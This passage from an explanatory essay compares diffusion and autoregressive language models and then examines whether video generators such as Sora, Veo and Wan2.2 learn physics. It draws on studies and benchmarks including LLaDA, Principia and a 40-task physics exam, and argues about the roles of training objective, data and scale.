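| Average of all tests in each comparison | 63.9 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

The base models are about equal, and the large gap appears only after further training. The researchers attribute most of it to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA didn't. This explanation is plausible, especially since the gap is widest in mathematics and programming, but they didn't test it.

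Google's results are also mixed. VentureBeat's *Beyond GPT architecture* reproduces scores that put Gemini Diffusion about level with the autoregressive Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on most programming tests, but behind it on hard science questions, 40.4% to 56.5%. Google hasn't published the size or training data of either model. DiffusionGemma is easier to compare because it started from the finished weights of a Gemma 4 model. It ran about three and a half times as fast as the original but did worse on every quality test reported in The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*.

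Converted models like this show that a language model's abilities don't depend on writing one token at a time. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports that converted models with up to 100 billion parameters remained competitive with their autoregressive counterparts. DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right, with only slightly worse results, so one set of parameters supports both ways of writing. Converted models can't show that diffusion training produces these abilities, since next-token training had already produced them.

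### What left-to-right order contributes

The fairest comparisons give diffusion and autoregressive models the same data and computation. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 small models this way. For each kind of diffusion model, they took the best loss it reached with $10^{20}$ operations and calculated how much computation an autoregressive model needed to match it. A diffusion model that could fill in blanks anywhere in the text needed 12.8 times as much computation as the autoregressive model.

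The gap shrank as the diffusion models became more sequential. With the most efficient design, models that wrote in blocks of 32 tokens needed 7.8 times as much computation, those with blocks of eight needed 4.6 times, and those with blocks of four needed 3.0 times. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks broadly followed the loss, and the autoregressive models scored highest. People write and read text in order, so it makes sense that a model needs less computation to learn it in that order.

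The results for LLaDA are more favourable to diffusion. Its developers trained autoregressive models on the same data for comparison. With the same amount of computation, the two kinds of model did about equally well overall on six tasks. At 1 billion parameters, they also had the same design. LLaDA did relatively well on exam questions and school maths, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, and relatively badly on PIQA, a test of physical common sense that they did use. The LLaDA experiments also went up to $10^{23}$ operations. Diffusion's disadvantage may therefore depend on the task or shrink with scale, but nobody has published a comparison like this at the scale of today's leading models.

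Diffusion language models can do better than autoregressive ones when text is scarce. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one model of each kind, both with 1.7 billion parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of Python code about 150 times, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one. Diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so the same text provides new prediction problems, whereas next-token training repeats the same ones.

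Researchers disagree about how much of this advantage comes from diffusion itself. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to the autoregressive model's input helped it, but the diffusion model still did better. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the advantage mainly to randomly removing tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can match or beat diffusion models when trained with similar random disruption and a penalty on large parameters. If so, a developer could get the benefit without giving up next-token prediction.

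Order also affects which mistakes a model makes. LLaDA's developers gave models one line of a famous Chinese poem and asked for the next or previous line.

| Model | Next line correct | Previous line correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B, instruction-tuned | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's two scores are much closer together, as we would expect if the reversal curse comes from learning text in one direction. But they are closer mostly because LLaDA scored poorly on the next line. It beat Qwen2.5 by only 4.4 points on the previous line, so the result is better evidence that diffusion makes a model's forward and backward recall more even than that it makes the model much better at working backward.

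### Predicting the next item or modelling the data?

Nie, Zhu and colleagues argue that a language model's main abilities come from modelling the distribution of text, and that next-token prediction is only one way to do that. LLaDA is good evidence for part of this, because it can learn from examples in a prompt without having been trained to predict the next token. This ability therefore doesn't require next-token prediction, though that may be the most efficient way to get it.

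The comparison doesn't show that modelling the data is enough by itself. LLaDA and Llama share more than that aim, since both are large transformers that learned to assign probabilities to tokens in trillions of words of human writing. LLaDA's developers also used small autoregressive models to help choose its mixture of training data. A different network, or one trained on a different kind of data, might fit its distribution equally well but learn less that is useful. The orbit transformer, for example, predicted the planets' motion accurately without learning Newton's law.

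LLaDA fills in blanks, yet it has similar abilities to models that predict the next word. Anyone who argues that a model can't understand or plan *because* it only predicts the next word has to explain that similarity, and the argument doesn't apply to LLaDA itself. Bender and colleagues' argument that text lacks meaning, however, applies to LLaDA as much as to BERT or GPT.

All these systems learn to predict hidden data from visible data, which is a more accurate description than calling them all next-token or next-pixel predictors. The hidden data is the next token for GPT, the masked tokens for LLaDA, and the clean video underneath the noise for Sora.

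The description excludes very little, however. It also fits a weather forecast, a crossword solver and a formula that estimates the price of a house from its floor area. It does exclude AlphaZero's training, which rewarded winning, and the reinforcement learning that DiffusionGemma went through after learning to denoise. But it fits both systems that can write a working program and systems that can only estimate house prices, so it doesn't help us tell them apart.

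## Do video models learn physics or only appearances?

A generated clip of a falling apple can look right because the model has learned something about gravity, or because apples usually fell in its training videos. In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world, and researchers were arguing about that claim within days. At first they relied mostly on a handful of clips, but they have since measured thousands.

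### The dispute over Sora

OpenAI reported that Sora gained several abilities as it scaled up training. People and scenery moved consistently as the camera moved around them. Sora could often keep track of an animal that left the frame or passed behind something. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a burger kept its bite marks. Given a caption that mentioned Minecraft, Sora could control the player and draw the game's world at the same time. OpenAI hadn't built in any assumptions about objects or three-dimensional space, and it called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale". It concluded that larger video models were a promising path to general simulators of the world. It also admitted that Sora got many basic interactions wrong. Glass didn't shatter properly, food didn't always change when someone ate it, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

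Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, argued that Sora had learned an implicit physics engine from large amounts of video, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI Sora launch leads to industry debate* (2024). The physics engine in a video game keeps a list of objects and their positions, and updates the list by explicit rules. Fan thought Sora had learned something comparable in its parameters during training, without anyone writing the rules.

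In *Sora's Surreal Physics*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described errors in the published clips, including a chair that levitates, wolf pups that appear and disappear, and a man who vanishes when he walks behind someone else. Babies of four or five months already have some grasp that hidden objects persist. Marcus predicted that more data wouldn't fix such errors, because the training videos don't contain them, so the fault must lie in how the system reconstructs a scene. In *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*, he called Sora at best a "semi-reliable guide to how the world looks", which is different from how the world works.

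OpenAI chose these clips, so the errors in them are stronger evidence than errors that users found by looking for them. But the clips don't establish Marcus's further claim that "No actual physics is ever modeled", because a system with a patchy representation of objects would also lose track of some of them. Similarly, Othello-GPT occasionally picked an illegal move, even though interventions showed that it used a representation of the board.

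### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, thought OpenAI should not be predicting pixels. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* quotes him as calling pixel generation "wasteful and doomed to failure" as a way to model the world for action. A text model can express its uncertainty by giving a probability to each symbol in a finite list, but video has no such list. A model that predicts a tree in the wind has to put every leaf somewhere, although the exact positions are unpredictable and hardly ever matter.

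LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Meta released a video version, V-JEPA, at almost the same time as Sora. It hides part of a video and predicts an abstract representation of the hidden part. Write $x$ for the visible part, $y$ for the hidden part, $f$ and $\bar f$ for the networks that turn video into vectors, and $g$ for the predictor. Training then reduces a distance of the form

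$$\lVert g(f(x))-\bar f(y)\rVert$$

The networks can leave the leaves out of the vectors altogether, and then nothing has to predict them. (This needs a safeguard, because a network that turned every video into the same vector would always predict perfectly and learn nothing.)

This criticism applies less directly to Sora, which predicted compressed patches instead of raw pixels. As a diffusion model, Sora also handled uncertainty by generating one possible video instead of an average of them all. Still, its compressed patches had to keep enough detail for a decoder to redraw the leaves, and a JEPA's vectors don't, so the two kinds of training reward different things. It's hard to tell how much this difference matters, partly because V-JEPA doesn't produce video and so can't be compared with Sora on tests of generated clips.

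### Representing a scene or simulating it

The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* (2024), distinguished two claims that people on both sides had treated as one. The first is that a video generator represents physical properties of a scene, such as depth, and uses them to draw a consistent picture. The second is that it runs a simulation, calculating each state of the scene from the state before. Sora removed noise from all the frames of a clip together, so it had no obvious step where it moved forward through time as a game engine does. It could still have represented depth and shape quite well.

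*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) cites probing studies suggesting that image and video generators encode some three-dimensional structure and motion. But a generator may not use the information a probe finds, and even one that uses depth may not encode how long a ball takes to fall.

The text prompt also makes it harder to tell whether a model has learned physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, it's unclear whether the model predicted the fall or just followed the prompt. A useful test therefore has to check something the prompt doesn't describe.

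### What became of Sora

OpenAI released a successor, Sora 2, in September 2025. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called earlier video models "overoptimistic" because they would bend reality to satisfy the prompt. If a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might teleport to the hoop. OpenAI wrote that in Sora 2 it would bounce off the backboard. This is the right kind of improvement to look for, since a simulator that can't show failure is no use for planning. But the announcement gave examples and no measurements.

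On March 24, 2026, six months after launching the Sora app, OpenAI announced that it was ending support for it, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) reported. OpenAI withdrew the product on April 26. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* confirms that the company dropped both the app and the model behind it, as part of wider cuts to side projects that used a lot of computing power. According to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*, finance chief Sarah Friar blamed a lack of compute, the app had already fallen in the charts, and the research team would move to long-term work on world models.

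Sora may still return. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays an October report that OpenAI was discussing access to the model with a film startup co-founded by Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. None of this is much evidence on whether video models learn physics. OpenAI dropped an expensive product but kept the researchers working on the question it had built the product to answer.

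### Balls that imitate their nearest neighbours

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what Sora or its rivals trained on, so it's hard to tell whether a model that generates a correct clip has learned a general rule or is reproducing a close match from its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by making the data themselves. They used a simulator to produce two-dimensional videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball following a parabola, then trained diffusion models on these videos from scratch. They gave each model the first few frames of a new clip, had it generate the rest, and measured the balls' speeds in the result.

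When the sizes and speeds fell within the range covered in training, the models were nearly perfect, and they improved with more data and parameters. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large, and adding data or parameters didn't help.

The model's mistakes came from copying the closest example in its training data, which Kang and colleagues call "case-based" generalisation. They trained a model on slow balls and fast balls but nothing in between, then started a clip with a ball at medium speed. The model tended to speed the ball up or slow it down until it resembled something from training. In another experiment, they trained on fast balls only, moving in both directions. Given a slow ball, the model sometimes sent it backward. A model that had learned the rule for constant motion would have kept each ball moving at the same speed and in the same direction.

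The models matched new cases to old ones by rather superficial features, with colour mattering most, then size, then speed, and shape least. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball would turn it into a blue square.

Adding variety to the training data helped, although adding more similar data hadn't. The team built scenes out of several kinds of object and tested the models on combinations they hadn't seen. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of clips that people judged physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%.

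This study is the clearest evidence that a video model's output can look perfect even when the model hasn't learned the law behind its data, as with the transformer that predicted planetary orbits. But the study used small models and plain shapes. Commercial generators train on an enormous variety of scenes, so far fewer of the situations users ask for will lie outside that range, though the study shows how a model is likely to behave when they do.

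### Mazes and other untrained tasks

The best case for video models comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind. They gave visual tasks to Veo 3, a video generator Google had released that summer, without training it further. For each task, they supplied a picture and an instruction, and Veo generated an eight-second video. They ran the same tasks on Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier.

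In one test, Veo had to move a marker through a five-by-five maze without crossing a wall. Veo 3 produced a correct clip for 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2. In another test, it had to pull the animals out of a picture and line them up. Veo 3 managed this for about 93% of the pictures, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. A problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeded in only one attempt out of seven on every maze would still solve nearly 80% of them within ten.

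Another reason for caution is that Google's system uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before the video model receives it, and the researchers treated the two as a single black box. They acknowledge that the language model probably solved some of the tasks. This is less likely for mazes, because they found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve such tasks from the picture alone.

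Even with these caveats, the result is difficult to reconcile with the view that a video model only morphs and splices. Nobody trained Veo to solve mazes, and when it keeps the marker inside the walls, it is following a constraint it could easily have broken. It also improved quickly between versions. But the walls of a maze are visible on the screen, unlike friction and mass. Veo 3's abilities were also uneven even among visual tasks. It could complete analogies that involved changes of colour or size, but did worse than guessing when they involved rotation or reflection.

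### Two blocks on a ramp

Measuring how well a generated clip follows physics is difficult. If a block slides down a ramp, almost any speed could be right, because the viewer doesn't know how heavy the block is, how rough the ramp is, how large the scene is or whether the clip is in slow motion.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues solved this in September 2026 by putting two objects in the same scene. Suppose two blocks of the same material but different masses slide down equal slopes. Each accelerates at

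$$a=g(\sin\theta-\mu\cos\theta)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $\theta$ the angle of the slope and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. Mass doesn't appear, so the blocks should reach the bottom together, whatever the scale or frame rate. The prompt describes the set-up but doesn't mention that they should arrive together, so the generator can't just follow instructions.

Their benchmark, Principia, has 529 such scenes covering eight phenomena, including bouncing, pendulums and springs. Each clip starts from a frame of a real recording, from which the team had edited out the experimenter and the release mechanism. Software then tracks both objects and compares two quantities, $F_1$ and $F_2$, that the law says should be equal:

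$$S=1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{|F_1|+|F_2|}$$

If one block takes 20 frames and the other 30, the score is $1-10/50=0.8$. All six generators tested scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard benchmark of visual quality, but none scored above 0.42 on Principia. The table shows three of the eight phenomena and the overall score.

| Generator | Friction | Gravity | Momentum | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, 14 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
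| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos-2.5, 14 billion | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos-2.5, 2 billion | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The overall score is the plain average of the scores for the eight phenomena, but two of those, momentum and projectile motion, don't use the formula. Their score is the share of scenes in which the correct object travels further. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on this measure, but no generator scored above 0.07 on momentum or 0.25 on projectile motion. Leaving these two out would raise the best model's overall score from 0.42 to 0.52.

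A generator seems to do so much worse than a coin because of how failed clips are treated. The software first checks that the objects move in roughly the right direction. *Principia* describes clips that fail this check as filtered out in its main text, but gives them a score of 0 in its appendix. The formula itself is lenient, since one quantity would have to be nearly four times the other to produce a score of 0.42. Averages this low, with a very wide spread between scenes, therefore probably mix many zeros with a good number of decent scores. In some clips the balls hover in the air, or the blocks never start to slide.

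The score of 0.42 reflects how often these models fail to produce the event at all, and how often the results for the two objects don't match when they do, rather than how much of Newton's laws the models get right. The measurements look sound, because real footage scored between 0.88 and 1.00 and simulated camera movement made little difference, except on projectiles, where a sideways pan could reverse the result.

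### Forty experiments, one screening rule

Principia covers only mechanics. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues added optics, fluids, melting, electromagnetism and surface tension, for 40 tasks in all. They generated four clips per task with each of eight models, 1,280 in total.

Every task has a relationship that software can measure on the screen. A ball dropped from rest, for example, should cover distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 in three equal intervals. The software turns each error $e$ into a score, usually with

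$$s=\frac{1}{1+|e|/a}$$

where $a$ is a tolerance fixed in advance for each measurement. An error equal to the tolerance gets half marks. The average of a task's measurements, multiplied by 100, is the physical score $P$.

The physical score, $P$, counts only if the clip passes a screen. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, rates from 0 to 100 how well the clip stays continuous and shows what the test needs. If this rating, $C$, is at least 80, the total score is $0.15C+0.85P$. Otherwise, it is only $0.15C$. A clip with a physical score of 60 gets a total of 64.5 if its rating is 90, but 11.9 if its rating is 79.

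The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76 out of 100. Since the screen can contribute at most 15 points, Seedance earned slightly more than half of the physics points. Performance varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Cosmos3-Super | Wan2.2, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water settles level in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 93.1 |
| Light reflects at the right angle | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
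| Pendulums of different mass swing in time | 80.4 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 35.6 |
| A ball accelerates evenly as it falls | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 | 22.7 |
| Ice with a stone inside melts in water | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 | 35.7 |

All eight models did well on the connected vessels, where the correct scene hardly changes and looks the way water usually looks. They did badly on free fall, although every free-fall clip passed the screen. The ball was present, stayed a ball and fell, but it didn't speed up properly. This is close to Marcus's distinction between how the world looks and how it works.

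The stone in the ice is harder. While the ice floats, the water has to support the stone's weight, so the stone displaces more water than its own volume. Once it sinks, it displaces only its volume, and the water level falls. No model got any credit for physics on this task. (Plenty of people would get it wrong too.)

If the software finishes but can't recover a required measurement, that measurement normally scores 0. Gao and colleagues say such a score doesn't prove that the video broke a physical law. They tested the software on 480 animations built to obey the laws, which scored 97.5 on average. It may do worse on generated video, which is probably harder to track than clean two-dimensional animations.

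The other four models were HunyuanVideo-1.5, LingBot-Video, CogVideoX1.5-5B and VBVR-Wan2.2. None of the eight is from Google or OpenAI, so other generators might score higher than 57.76, the best score in this group.

### Why benchmarks disagree

Video models score much higher on other benchmarks, often because those tests are easier. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks videos against five laws, such as that objects don't float or pass through each other, and scores each law 0 or 1. A ball that falls at a steady speed doesn't break the rule against floating, so a generator can get close to full marks on a checklist like this and still fail Gao and colleagues' free-fall test.

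Many benchmarks also use a vision-language model as the judge, and these models judge physics poorly. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four of them clips that either obeyed or broke a physical law. The best was right about two thirds of the time, and the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gao and colleagues cite a similar finding for GPT-5.5, which correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in a clip but only 64.6% of those about the physics. A judge with this weakness will tend to give high scores to clips in which the right things are present and nothing looks odd.

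A third approach compares a generated clip with a recording of what really happened. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) used this approach for their benchmark, Physics-IQ, in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, and concluded that visual realism doesn't imply physical understanding. The risk here is instead that the test can underrate a model. A glass can fall off a table in many ways, and a generator scores lower if it shows a physically possible fall that differs from the recorded one.

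Two careful tests of physics can give the same video generator very different scores. If a generator made everything fall at constant speed, a ball dropped from twice the height of another would take twice as long to land. Under real gravity, the ratio of the heights would equal the square of the ratio of the times, so Principia would compare the height ratio, 2, with the squared time ratio, 4, and give a score of 0.67. Gao and colleagues' test, which follows one ball as it falls, would give the same generator less than 0.1, before counting the points for visual consistency. Their formula is also stricter. A 10% error lowers the score by about 0.05 in Principia, but by half in their free-fall test.

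This makes it pointless to compare 0.42 on one benchmark with 57.76 on another. Human opinion can't settle which is right either, because people often disagree. Gao and colleagues asked people to rate clips for physical correctness, then checked how often two sources ranked a pair of clips the same way. Two human raters agreed on 57% of pairs. The measuring software agreed with a human rater on 52%, and a vision-language model did so on 43%.

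On every test that measures a quantity rather than viewers' impressions, current generators fall far short of real footage or correct animations, even when their clips look excellent. But these tests require more than everyday physical intuition. Many people would expect the heavier block to win the race down the ramp, and nobody concludes that they perceive only appearances. Failing to match Newton's laws is therefore weaker evidence that a generator has learned only appearances than losing track of a man when he passes behind his friend.

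### The objective, the data or the scale?

OpenAI bet on scale, and the results since then are mixed. In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the larger Wan2.2 model scored twice as high as the smaller one and improved on seven of the eight phenomena, though it also generated video at a different frame rate, so size may not be the only cause. The larger Cosmos model gained much less and got worse at bouncing. The paper concludes that larger networks don't improve physical consistency, but its results suggest that scale often helps, though not reliably. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, scale improved models only within the range of their training.

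That points to the training data. Web video includes slow motion, cartoons, cuts and special effects, so it shows objects falling at many different speeds. An earlier study by Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that objects in generated videos fall as if gravity were weaker than Earth's. Careful experiments with paired objects must also be rare in web video. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of training data matters. VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan2.2 with additional training on visual reasoning problems, scored 95.8 on reflected light and 0 on a bouncing ball, while the ordinary version scored 0 and 85.7. Their averages over all 40 tasks differed by only two points. The additional training changed which tasks the model did well on without raising its average much, which isn't what we would expect from a model that had learned general laws.

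The training objective probably makes the problem worse. A generator's loss is spread over every patch of every frame, and most patches show background, so a ball that lands three frames late affects very few of them. Training will get the texture of the table right long before it gets the ball's timing right. But the objective doesn't make physics impossible to learn. Liu and colleagues' networks learned to represent gravitational forces by predicting positions, once the set-up favoured it, and Kang and colleagues' models did very well wherever their data was dense.

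Developers can also add other objectives after pretraining, as they do with language models. Gao and colleagues describe several methods that reward a generator for motion that fits measured physics. The survey *World Models* leaves open whether passive video can ever be enough, or whether a system also has to act on the world and see what happens. It concludes that current generators capture regularities that go along with physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws.

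Separating the effects of the objective, model size and data would require training the same network on the same real-world video with different objectives, then varying the size and the data in turn. For now, gaps in the data look like the most direct cause of the failures, because more varied data fixed them in the one study that controlled everything. The objective explains why training tolerates those gaps, and scale helps a model mainly with the kinds of scene it has already seen.
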